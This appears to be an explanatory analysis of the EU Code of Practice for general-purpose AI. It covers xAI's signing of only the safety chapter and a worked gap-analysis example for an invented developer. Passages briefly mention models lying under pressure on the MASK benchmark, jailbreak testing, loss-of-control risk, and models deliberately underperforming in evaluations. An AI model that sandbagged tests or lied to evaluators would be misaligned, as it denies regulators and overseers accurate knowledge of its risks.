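Eight small organisations disappeared from the list of signatories between mid-April and the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission's page gives no reason. They may have withdrawn, perhaps because they did not want the AI Office to hold them to the Code once it could impose fines. Or the AI Office may have removed them because they did not develop general-purpose models. The signing form was open to "potential future" providers as well as existing ones, so being on the first list did not prove that an organisation had a model on the market.

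No major developer left the Code when the number of signatories fell from 28 to 21. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were on the first list and are still signatories. No large company that stayed outside in 2025 had joined by September 2026.

### What a company gains and gives up by signing

Signatories get lighter supervision and more certainty about what the AI Office will check. They also have a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, where they discuss how to apply the Code consistently. Companies such as Google can regularly argue there for a lenient reading of measures they dislike. Meta has to make its case to the AI Office separately.

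In return, a signatory makes public commitments, some of which go further than the law. A rights holder can use the complaints procedure to challenge a signatory for breaking a commitment in the Copyright chapter, even one that the Act does not require. The AI Office will check these additional commitments along with the rest.

A company outside the Code can choose its own methods and change them without breaking a public promise. It might handle copyright complaints through its ordinary legal department or use a different format for its risk assessments. But it has to explain why its methods are good enough. For a small company without a large legal team, this could easily cost more than following the Code. The Code also asks less of smaller providers where its copyright measures have to be proportionate.

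Signing the Copyright chapter offers relatively little legal certainty, because the Code does not bind the national courts and the Court of Justice, which decide whether a developer has infringed copyright. The Safety and Security chapter offers much more, because it is so unclear what measures satisfy Article 55. A developer of the most advanced models could therefore reasonably reject the Copyright chapter and sign the Safety and Security chapter. Refusing both, as Meta did, is harder to justify on grounds of legal certainty. It makes more sense for a company that highly values control over its own safety procedures and can sustain a longer argument with the regulator.

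Neither decision is permanent, since the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and signatories can decide whether to sign each new version. A company that stayed outside in 2025 could also have waited to see how the AI Office treated signatories during the first year, when the Commission could not impose fines, before deciding whether to sign. Meta had still not signed a month after that year ended.

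## Signing only one chapter: the legal effect and the case of xAI

On 31 July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, announced that it would sign the Code's Safety and Security chapter. In a statement quoted in Shah's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that part of the Act and the Code promotes AI safety but other parts are "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It did not immediately tell Reuters whether it would sign the other two chapters. It had still not signed them in September 2026, by which time it had become part of SpaceX and was called SpaceXAI.

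xAI gave a specific reason for rejecting the Copyright chapter, which it called an over-reach, but none for rejecting the Transparency chapter. Its complaint was also partly about the Act itself, and staying out of two chapters does not change what the Act requires of it.

xAI had a weak record on safety reporting when it signed the chapter. Two weeks earlier, Nolan (2025) reported that the company had released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model. xAI said it had tested the model internally but gave no details. The chapter requires signatories to send the AI Office a detailed report on every new model with systemic risk.

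### What xAI can rely on, duty by duty

On its page about the Code, the European Commission says that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". This follows from the Commission's FAQ on signing, which says that a company that opts out of a chapter loses the Code's benefits "in that respect". xAI can therefore use the Code to prove that it meets its safety duties, but on transparency and copyright it is in the same position as a company that signed nothing.

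The wording of the Act is less clear, because Article 53(4) refers to providers "who do not adhere" to a code and does not mention partial adherence. The Commission looks at each duty separately. Otherwise, xAI would either not have to demonstrate anything on copyright, because signing one chapter counted as adherence, or get no benefit from its signature even for Article 55, because only signing the whole Code counted. The Act's structure supports the Commission's approach, since Articles 53(4) and 55(2) each concern only the duties in their own article.

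| Duty | What xAI can rely on | What xAI must show itself |
|---|---|---|
| Art. 53(1)(a): technical documentation | No signed chapter, though it can reuse facts from its safety reports | That its documentation contains everything in Annex XI |
| Art. 53(1)(b): information for downstream providers | No signed chapter | That its customers receive everything in Annex XII |
| Art. 53(1)(c): copyright policy | No signed chapter | That it has a policy, and that the policy detects and respects rights reservations |
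| Art. 53(1)(d): training-content summary | The Commission's template, as for every provider | That it has published a complete summary |
| Art. 55(1): evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity | The Safety and Security chapter | That it does what the chapter requires |

For Article 55, xAI has to show that it follows the safety chapter, but it doesn't have to persuade the AI Office that the chapter's methods are adequate. For copyright, it has to describe its measures and explain why they are adequate. The possible reduction in fines is similarly limited, because xAI has made commitments under the Code only on safety.

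### Where the chapters overlap

A company that follows the Safety and Security chapter produces much of the information it needs for its technical documentation. Under Measure 7.1, the model report must give a high-level description of the model's architecture, training method and data. Under Measure 10.1, signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, how the model fits into AI systems, their evaluations and their safety mitigations. They must keep these records for at least ten years after release and give them to the AI Office on request. The full text of the chapter is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

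Section 2 of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk and covers evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture. Measure 10.1 of the Code follows it closely and repeats its phrase about how software components "build or feed into each other". xAI could therefore argue that it is relying on the Code for this part of its technical documentation, although the duty is in Article 53. The argument might fail because the Commission's page links the chapter only to Article 55, but xAI's records would be the same either way.

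Section 1 of Annex XI applies to ordinary general-purpose models too, and its overlap with the safety chapter is much smaller. It requires details such as the number of parameters, the licence, the provenance of the training data, the computing power used and the known or estimated energy consumption. A high-level account of the training data in a model report would probably not be enough, and the safety chapter does not require an energy figure.

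The chapter is little help with the other duties in Article 53. Signatories send the model report to the AI Office, not to downstream providers. They must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The chapter suggests reviewing training data for signs of tampering, but not for rights reservations.

xAI can submit the same facts in its model reports and its technical documentation. It should also face fewer questions about architecture and training than Meta, because the AI Office already has its model reports. On copyright, the AI Office knows no more about xAI than about a company that signed nothing. The overlap also carries a risk for xAI, because the AI Office can compare the model reports with the technical documentation and ask about any contradictions.

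### Whether the Act allows selective signing

Article 56(7) is the only provision on signing part of a code. It lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to adhere to the code. Providers whose models pose no systemic risk may limit their adherence to the duties in Article 53, unless they explicitly declare an interest in joining the full code. xAI instead limited its adherence to the duties in Article 55, leaving out those in Article 53.

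It is almost certainly a provider of models with systemic risk. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the model in a "1.5T-scale" family, which presumably means 1.5 trillion parameters. In SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6, the company reports more than 10 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or part of a word). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

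6 × (1.5 × 10^12) × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25

That is nine times the threshold. The true figure could be lower if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do. If it was trained on 10 trillion tokens, it would have to use fewer than about one in nine of its parameters for each token to stay below 10^25.

One could read Article 56(7) as forbidding what xAI did. Because the Act expressly allows one group of providers to limit their adherence, perhaps other providers must accept the whole code or none of it. This reading makes some sense, since transparency matters most for developers of the most powerful models.

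But a code is voluntary, so xAI could have signed nothing. This argument implies that the Act favours that over signing the most demanding chapter, which would be strange. Also, Article 56(7) concerns whom the AI Office may invite and how much it may expect of them, while the right to rely on a code comes from Articles 53(4) and 55(2), which grant it separately for each set of duties. The limit in Article 56(7) is probably meant to spare smaller developers from systemic-risk commitments that are irrelevant to their models.

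The Commission clearly takes the permissive view, since it lists xAI's signature and has explained its consequences. For ordinary providers, it goes further than Article 56(7), which allows them to limit themselves to Article 53 as a whole, corresponding to the Transparency and Copyright chapters together. Under the FAQ's rule on opt-outs, they could sign just one of the two.

### Signing the safety chapter voluntarily, and withdrawing

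A provider may also sign the Safety and Security chapter even if it has no model with systemic risk and does not intend to develop one, which the last part of Article 56(7) allows for. The European Commission then expects the provider to specify which of its models the chapter's measures will cover.

A provider with no duties under Article 55 gains little in law by signing the Safety and Security chapter, because it has no compliance to prove. It might still sign to reassure customers, or to have its procedures working in case its plans change. But it would be publicly committing to measures the Act does not require of it, and the AI Office could check whether it follows them. Most small developers have no good reason to sign the chapter.

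A signatory may withdraw from the Code "at any time", and the FAQ mentions no notice period or requirement to give reasons. Its legal duties continue after withdrawal. If xAI withdrew, it would have to show by its own means that it meets Article 55, and the AI Office would still have every report xAI had already sent.

The position is less clear for long-term promises, such as keeping incident records for at least five years. These presumably end when a company stops being a signatory, unless another law also requires them. Deleting the records would still be unwise, since the company would need them as evidence once it could no longer rely on the Code.

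The FAQ does not say whether a full signatory can drop a single chapter. The signatory could probably get the same result by withdrawing and signing again, opting out of that chapter. xAI could also add the Copyright or Transparency chapter at any time.

### How far xAI follows the chapter it signed

xAI published a new risk management framework soon after its announcement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) dates it to 20 August 2025. The company replaced it at the end of December with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, in which xAI (2025) declared that it complied with California's law on frontier AI.

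The December framework covered two broad kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control, and set a numerical limit for each. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry and was dishonest in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model lies under pressure. The MASK limit was very lenient, since it allowed a model to lie almost half the time.

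By April 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had a section on harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks that the Code requires signatories to assess. In the next version of its framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) cites the Safety and Security chapter as the source of its terminology and early analysis. The framework's four main risks now match the Code's: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The steps for analysing each risk also match the chapter's, from gathering general information to monitoring the model after release.

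xAI adopted some of the chapter's wording almost unchanged. Like other signatories, it promises to go ahead with a model only if the systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". It also promises to maintain a "Security Goal", the chapter's term for a statement of which attackers the company's security should withstand.

The public framework is vaguer on how xAI decides whether a risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1, signatories must define measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. xAI mentions reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" but does not define them, and the framework no longer includes the numerical limits from December. xAI also promises to report incidents "within the required deadlines" but does not list them. The chapter sets these at 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, depending on the harm.

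These gaps do not prove that xAI is breaking its commitments. Signatories must give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it, but may publish a summary without sensitive details. The AI Office may therefore have tiers that are missing from the public version. The public version shows that xAI has organised its work around the Code, but not whether its limits are strict.

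The dates fit the Code as well. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. xAI's framework took effect exactly two weeks before Grok 4.5 reached that market on 14 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reports that the model launched publicly on 9 July and that no model card was available. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, the day of the EU release. xAI may have held the model back in Europe until its paperwork was ready, though it has not said so.

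The cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 mostly cover what the models can do, with tests of cyber and biological capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks, honesty and sycophancy. With its usual safeguards removed, Grok 4.5 reproduced 80.4% of the known vulnerabilities in one cyber test, more than Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither card has a section on harmful manipulation, although Grok 4.20's card did and xAI's own framework treats it as a main risk. The omission is hard to explain, but the confidential model report may cover manipulation.

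xAI released Grok 4.6 only a month after Grok 4.5. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that affects its risk assessment must complete a new full assessment and update its report before releasing the change. xAI trained Grok 4.6 for longer and describes it as more capable and autonomous, so the measure very probably applied. xAI would then have had a few weeks to do work that many companies spread over months, although the chapter allows signatories to reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still valid.

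### What xAI has published for the duties outside its signature

The model cards show part of what xAI's technical documentation would contain: the accepted inputs and outputs, the ways to access the model, the acceptable use policy and a short account of training. The section on training describes the data as public, internally generated or covered by "the necessary rights". It gives no figures for computing power or energy use, so the cards alone would not satisfy Annex XI.

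The cards also give downstream providers some of the information they need, including that Grok 4.6 accepts text and images but produces only text. xAI could supply the rest in its developer documentation or under contract.

xAI appears not to have published a separate copyright policy, which the Act allows. Signatories commit to "drawing up, keeping up-to-date and implementing" their policy, in the text of the Copyright chapter reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. xAI would be wise to have evidence of all three, because a policy that nobody applies is hardly "in place", as Article 53(1)(c) requires.

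The best public evidence on copyright is in the training-content summaries. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* identifies the Grok 4.5 summary as xAI's first. xAI finished it on 8 July 2026, almost a year after the duty to publish one began. Whether xAI was late with earlier models depends on when and how it released them in the EU. If it released Grok 4.20 there in April 2026, for example, a summary was due immediately, unless the model counts as an update of one that was on the market before August 2025.

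In the template, providers state whether they have signed a Code of Practice "that includes commitments to respect reservations of rights". xAI answered "No", which is correct for a company that signed only the safety chapter, because the question covers only the copyright commitments. The answer does not support Maynard's conclusion that xAI has not signed the Code at all.

The company noticeably expanded the summary on 12 August, the day it released Grok 4.6 and ten days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

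| Subject | 8 July 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | xAI LLC | SpacexAI LLC, "formerly known as xAI LLC" |
| Rights reservations | Respects opt-out signals; the only example is users of X | Adds that it respects instructions not to use crawled web content for training |
| Piracy websites | Nothing | Uses a US government list as a signal when excluding sites |
| Crawled domains | Types of website only | Types of website, plus X by name |
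| Models used for synthetic data | "Grok" | Grok 4.3, among others |

The July version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gave the AI Office almost no basis for assessing xAI's copyright measures. It described an opt-out for users of X, a platform under the same ownership, which does not help a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of Grok. The August version covers websites in general, but xAI still does not name robots.txt or any other protocol it obeys, so a publisher cannot tell from it how to express a reservation that xAI's crawler will recognise.

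On piracy, xAI now refers to websites "recognized as persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright", the same words used in the Code's Copyright chapter, which it refused to sign. But xAI's commitment is weaker. Signatories must exclude sites that courts or public authorities in the EU or the wider European Economic Area have recognised as infringing on a commercial scale. xAI treats the US Trade Representative's list only as a "signal", and that list might not include a site that a European court has found to be infringing.

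xAI could defend this as an alternative means. The Act does not mention piracy websites, and a company might reasonably prefer one international list to the decisions of many national courts. It would have to explain what happens to a site that a European court has condemned and the US list omits.

The list of domains is a clearer problem because the template leaves less room for alternatives. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers are supposed to list the top 10% of crawled domains, measured by the amount of content taken from them, but xAI named one. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin gave the Grok 4.5 summary a C for both transparency and usefulness, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

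xAI has also published a summary for a second model. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Voice* (2026) has the same date as the model's EU release, 29 July. The company now seems to prepare these documents routinely, whatever it thinks of the law behind them.

### The lawsuit against California's disclosure law

xAI is fighting a similar duty in the United States. Since 1 January 2026, California's law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued to block it in the last days of December 2025. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains the two constitutional arguments: that the law takes the company's trade secrets in breach of the Fifth Amendment, and that it compels speech in breach of the First. In the complaint, the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying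 disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

On 5 March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" and found that it had not shown it was likely to win (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports greater transparency, filed a brief on 22 July (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy expected a ruling later in the year (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026).

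The case has no direct effect in the EU, where the US Constitution gives xAI no defence, but it helps explain why the EU summaries are so thin. A company that tells a US court its datasets are valuable because they are secret has a strong reason not to name them in a public EU document. However, xAI filed its EU summary during the appeal, which showed that it can describe its data in general terms without revealing the details, and California could use that against it.

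### What the merger with SpaceX means for the signature

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Park. The combined company listed its shares in June, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). The European Commission's list of signatories still used the old name in September.

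A new owner does not by itself cancel a company's commitments, and the legal entity that signed the safety chapter apparently still provides Grok in the EU. The August training summary names SpacexAI LLC, with the same Palo Alto address and the same authorised representative in Tallinn as before. The model cards describe SpaceXAI as a trade name of XAI LLC, while the summary presents it as the entity's new legal name, but both descriptions refer to the same company.

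This could change if SpaceX reorganised the business. If SpaceX or another subsidiary began to offer Grok in the EU under its own name, that company would become the provider. In a full legal merger, the successor would normally take over xAI's obligations, but a company that bought only the models might not. The FAQ on signing does not cover successors. The easiest solution would be for the new provider to sign the form itself, which would also let it choose different chapters.

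The merger may matter more for fines. The Act sets the maximum fine partly as a share of the provider's worldwide turnover but doesn't specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. The Commission usually includes it in competition cases. If it did the same here, a breach of the copyright duty could cost xAI considerably more now that it is part of SpaceX.

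## How a provider outside the Code builds and files a gap analysis

xAI has to make its own case on copyright and transparency, and a company that signed nothing has to make one for every duty. The European Commission suggests setting it out as a gap analysis against the Code.

No rule prescribes a layout, but a useful gap analysis states, for each duty, what the law requires, the matching measure in the Code, what the company does, its evidence, how its approach differs from the Code, and why the company still meets the duty.

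### Working from the Act to the Code

The company should start with the Act, because it is binding. If it started with the Code, it would produce a list of departures from a voluntary document and might miss duties that no chapter covers, such as publishing the training-content summary.

A provider needs to estimate its model's training compute to find out which duties apply. The European Commission (2025) accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%, and expects it to document its assumptions. For a model that may pose systemic risk, the estimate includes the compute used to generate private synthetic training data. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used for all 100. It can leave out compute used for safety testing and exploratory research.

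The company then splits each duty into its parts. Article 53(1)(c), for example, requires a copyright policy that includes a way to detect and respect rights reservations. A company could easily have a copyright policy but no way to detect reservations.

Finding the matching measure is mostly easy, because the Code's drafters listed the relevant provisions under each commitment. For instance, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues link the commitment on risk analysis to Article 55(1) and recital 114 in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Working out what a loosely worded measure would require is harder. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* helps with Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company manages systemic risk, and includes a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. Companies that wrote a gap analysis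 before it came out on 28 October 2026 may want to recheck their analysis of Commitment 8.

When the company describes its own measures, it should mark each one as in place or planned, with a date, because the Commission's instructions are inconsistent about whether to report plans or finished measures.

The last entry, the reason, needs a legal argument that the company's measure does what the wording of the Act requires. A statement such as "We take security very seriously" does not help an official decide whether protection is "adequate".

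A gap against the Code is not by itself a gap against the Act. The European Commission's Q&A describes the Code as "a way" to demonstrate compliance and denies that it creates new obligations. A non-signatory that skips one of the Code's measures may therefore still comply with the Act. An official could argue that, because the Code adds nothing to the Act, the company must be skipping part of the Act, but that would mistake one way of proving compliance for the obligation itself.

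A company can also match the Code and still fall short of the Act's wording, so each row of the gap analysis needs two conclusions, one about the Code and one about the Act.

### A worked example

Larkfield, an invented Canadian developer, has signed no part of the Code. In March 2026, it releases a model in the EU through an API and keeps the weights private. It estimates that training took 5 × 10^25 operations. Even if that estimate is 30% too high, the true figure is about 3.8 × 10^25, well above the threshold for systemic risk, so all eight duties apply.

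Its first draft includes these six rows:

| Duty | Code measure | What Larkfield does | Evidence | Difference | Larkfield's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, Art. 53(1)(a) and (b) | Transparency 1.1: contents of the Model Documentation Form | Keeps a technical file and a customer guide | Index linking each annex item to a page | Own layout; less detail on energy | The annexes set the content |
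| Copyright opt-outs, Art. 53(1)(c) | Copyright 1.3: obey robots.txt | Obeys it, but a contractor does not | Crawler logs | The contractor's crawling | The contractor is responsible |
| Risk mitigation, Art. 55(1)(b) | Safety 4.1: measurable risk tiers | Uses tiers for three risks and an expert panel for manipulation | Test results, panel minutes | No tier for manipulation | No reliable test exists |
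| Evaluation, Art. 55(1)(a) | Safety, Appendix 3.5: independent outside evaluators | Tests in-house; hires outsiders for cyber risks only | Test reports | No outside tests for three risks | The Act allows internal testing |
| Cybersecurity, Art. 55(1)(d) | Safety 6.1, 6.2 and Appendix 4 | Encrypts the weights and keeps the keys in a central hardware vault | Outside penetration test | Different key storage | Equal protection |
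| Incident reports, Art. 55(1)(c) | Safety 9.3: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Reports every incident within 7 days | Written procedure, practice drill | Slower for two kinds of incident | The Act sets no number of days |

Some of these rows hold up much better than others.

### Documentation and copyright

Larkfield can keep its layout if the documentation has the content that the Act's annexes require. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) allows even signatories to use another format, as long as they record all the information the Form requires.

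Energy use is a likely weak point, especially for a company that rents its computing power. The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" and lets a provider work it out from the computing resources used. Suppose each of Larkfield's chips performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second on average and drew 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

(5 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1.25 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 35 million chip-hours

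35 million hours × 1.4 kW = 49 million kWh, or 49,000 MWh

With its assumptions written down, this is a reasonable estimate for training. Signatories are also asked to report on the Form how much computation the model needs to perform a sample task once it is in use, because the Form's drafters count running the model as part of the model's energy consumption. Larkfield should add a similar figure or explain why it reads Annex XI more narrowly.

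The number of parameters raises the opposite problem. Annex XII of the EU AI Act requires downstream providers to receive the "number of parameters", but the Form gives them only one of eight ranges, such as 500 billion to 1 trillion. The AI Office gets the exact figure on request. If Larkfield copied the Form, it would match the Code but give its customers less than the annex literally requires. It could argue that the range protects trade secrets, and the Commission could hardly call the range inadequate after accepting it from signatories. Giving customers the exact number would avoid the dispute.

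The copyright row shows a gap against both the Code and the Act. In the text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, Measure 1.3 covers crawlers that other companies run on a signatory's behalf. The Act doesn't mention crawlers, but it requires a policy to identify and comply with rights reservations. A policy that lets a supplier ignore those reservations does not meet that requirement, so Larkfield's reason fails.

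Larkfield can change the contract and check the contractor's logs in future, but it has already trained the model on the articles. The European Commission does not require retraining where it is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, provided the company discloses and justifies this. That concession covers only models on the market before 2 August 2025, so Larkfield would have to propose a remedy, such as licensing the articles or removing them before the next training run. The AI Office might not accept it.

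Obeying robots.txt might not be enough either. A photographer could reserve rights in an image file's metadata, which a crawler that reads only robots.txt would miss. Measure 1.3 commits signatories only to following robots.txt and other standardised or generally agreed protocols, but it expressly leaves rights holders free to reserve their rights "in any appropriate manner".

Communia reports that the chair of the copyright group thought the Code could demand full compliance only with robots.txt, then the only international standard. Communia and the rights holders wanted signatories to commit to all future standards too. By December 2025, the Commission was consulting on which other protocols developers should respect, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* (2025). Larkfield should list every protocol its crawlers recognise and explain why it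 omits any that rights holders commonly use.

### Risk thresholds and outside evaluation

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories define measurable tiers of capability and add a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that miss some of a model's capabilities and for safeguards that users get around.

For biological weapons, Larkfield measures how much the model helps novices plan a restricted laboratory procedure. It considers an increase of 20 percentage points in their success rate unacceptable and sets its working limit at 15 to leave a margin. The model raises the rate by 9 points. This closely follows the Code's approach, though Larkfield would still need to justify the 20-point threshold.

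For manipulation, Larkfield relies on an expert panel's judgement. This departs from the Code, which requires signatories to use tiers for four risks, including manipulation. Article 55 requires Larkfield to assess and mitigate the risk but doesn't mention tiers, so a panel could be adequate.

If the panel decided what would be unacceptable before seeing the results, the AI Office can check whether Larkfield kept to its own rule. Otherwise, the panel could have approved almost anything. However, writing down a precise criterion in advance comes close to creating the tier that Larkfield said was impossible.

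Outside evaluation is the clearest example of a gap against the Code that is not a gap against the Act. The Code requires signatories to use qualified evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of them, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. Larkfield uses outside evaluators for only one of the four risks. But Annex XI requires providers to describe "internal and/or external adversarial testing", where applicable, so the Act allows for testing by a company's own staff.

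Larkfield still has to show that its internal tests are good enough. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, and testers are expected to have access to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. If Larkfield gave its team three days with the public version, the AI Office could reasonably doubt the results, whoever employed the testers.

The European Commission has also promised to take into account that outside evaluation is a young field with inconsistent methods. Larkfield could strengthen its case cheaply by advertising for evaluators. The Code gives a 20-business-day public call as an example of a sufficient search. A record of such a call finding nobody would be better evidence than a statement that nobody was available.

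### Model weights and incident deadlines

Signatories must protect their models against insiders and outside criminals, among others. The Code describes the outside group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. Appendix 4 lists the protections, including encryption with at least 256-bit security and a register of every device that stores the weights. Signatories are to keep the encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip inside a computer.

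Larkfield keeps its keys in a central hardware vault instead. A signatory could do this too, because Measure 6.2 allows alternatives that achieve the same objective. Larkfield can therefore justify the vault with the Code's own reasoning. It names the objective, describes the vault and attaches the results of a test in which outside specialists tried to steal the keys.

The Code also exempts signatories from applying its security commitment to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. By 2026, this exemption could well cover a model of Larkfield's size. Larkfield can't simply copy it, because the EU AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for every model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure, with no such exemption. Larkfield could argue that less protection is adequate when thieves have little to gain, but it should keep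 the security row in its gap analysis.

The row on incidents needs a change. The Code's deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Code | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 7 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days | 7 days |
| Death | 10 days | 7 days |
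| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 7 days |

Larkfield reports the last two sooner than the Code requires and the first two later. The faster reports don't make up for the slower ones, because reporting a death promptly doesn't help a hospital that has lost power. Article 55 does say only "without undue delay", but Article 73 of the Act, on high-risk AI systems, sets a two-day limit for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It would be hard to argue that seven days is prompt enough when a more powerful model causes the same harm.

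Larkfield should adopt the two-day limit. For cybersecurity breaches, where the difference is only two days, it could keep its own deadline and explain what its staff do in the extra time. It also needs a plan for follow-up reports. Signatories update their report at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and send a final one within 60 days of resolving it.

After this review, Larkfield has one clear breach to fix, one deadline to shorten and one contestable judgement about manipulation. The other differences are defensible. Larkfield should make the changes before filing, because reporting a breach in its gap analysis would give the AI Office an obvious starting point for questions.

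### A small open-weight model

The document is much shorter for a developer that releases its weights under a qualifying licence and stays below 10^25 operations. If the developer estimates 6 × 10^24 operations, the model remains below the threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher, at 7.8 × 10^24. With an estimate of 8 × 10^24, the same margin would take it to 1.04 × 10^25, so the developer would need to calculate more carefully.

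The developer first shows that it qualifies for the open-source exemption. It records the licence, where anyone can download the weights, and the published information on the model's architecture and use. That information must cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and how to build it into a product. The European Commission allows the developer to sell optional support or a premium version with extra tools, as long as the model itself remains free and openly available.

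The file then needs no rows on documentation, evaluation, risk thresholds, security or incidents. The provider must still produce the training-content summary, but it only needs to compare its copyright policy with the five measures in the Code's copyright chapter. A small developer could probably do this in a few pages.

Measure 1.3's commitments on opt-outs apply to developers that crawl the web or have someone do it for them. Many small developers instead use public datasets that others collected. According to the chapter, copyright law still applies to content that third parties scraped, particularly where rights holders have opted out. Rather than just writing "not applicable", these developers should record where each dataset came from, whether its creators respected opt-outs, and what the developer did if they hadn't.

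Measure 1.4, on infringing outputs, is also awkward for open-weight models, because users can remove any filter after downloading the model. The developer can still reduce memorisation by deleting duplicates from the training data. Beyond that, it can point out that the Code calls only for proportionate safeguards and a warning to users.

### Evidence that could persuade the AI Office

Test results are the most direct evidence that a provider has met its safety duties, but they are hard to interpret without the test method. If Larkfield reports that its model refused 98% of dangerous requests, the AI Office would need to know who wrote the requests and how hard the testers tried to get round the refusals. Signatories to the Code commit to guarding against models that deliberately underperform in tests, and to supplying at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant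 evaluation. A non-signatory can provide the same samples with little effort.

Even careful tests depend on the company's own choices. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Larkfield could do something similar now by recording the alternatives it considered. The AI Office would learn more from a note explaining why Larkfield chose a limit of 20 percentage points instead of 10 than from another page of results.

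An audit adds an outsider's judgement, particularly on security, where staff may overlook weaknesses in systems they built. But it covers only what the company asked the auditor to examine. A clean report on Larkfield's office network would not show whether the data centre that holds the weights is secure. The report's age also matters, since a company may change its systems several times in a year.

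International standards can help with procedures. In its Guidelines, the European Commission says the AI Office may take technical standards into account when it assesses cybersecurity, accountability and governance. The Code likewise lets signatories rely on international standards to the extent that those standards cover its provisions. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard for managing information security, would support Larkfield's security row, but it would not show that the model is safe to release or give Larkfield a presumption of conformity.

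Larkfield might also reuse a framework written for a US state law. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Much of the work on biological weapons and cyberattacks would therefore carry over. But the law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, twice Larkfield's figure. It also defines catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries and property damage, while the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Larkfield would have to add at least manipulation, as xAI did when it rewrote the framework it had used for California.

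All these documents describe what a company has decided or measured. Evidence that staff follow the rules is often more convincing and easier to collect. Examples include a log of requests from publishers, minutes of a meeting that delayed a release, and a record of how long staff took to report a practice incident.

### Filing, confidentiality and updates

Larkfield has to send the document through EU SEND, like the other reports the European Commission expects from providers. The Commission offers technical guidance on using the platform. Because Larkfield is based outside the EU, its authorised representative could file the document on its behalf.

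The Commission sets no deadline for these reports. Signatories send their model report by the time they release the model, or up to 15 business days later if they supply an interim report and the AI Office believes they are acting in good faith. Larkfield would be sensible to follow the same timetable. If it waited for a formal request, it would have to write the document by the AI Office's deadline, with staff who might no longer remember why they made each decision.

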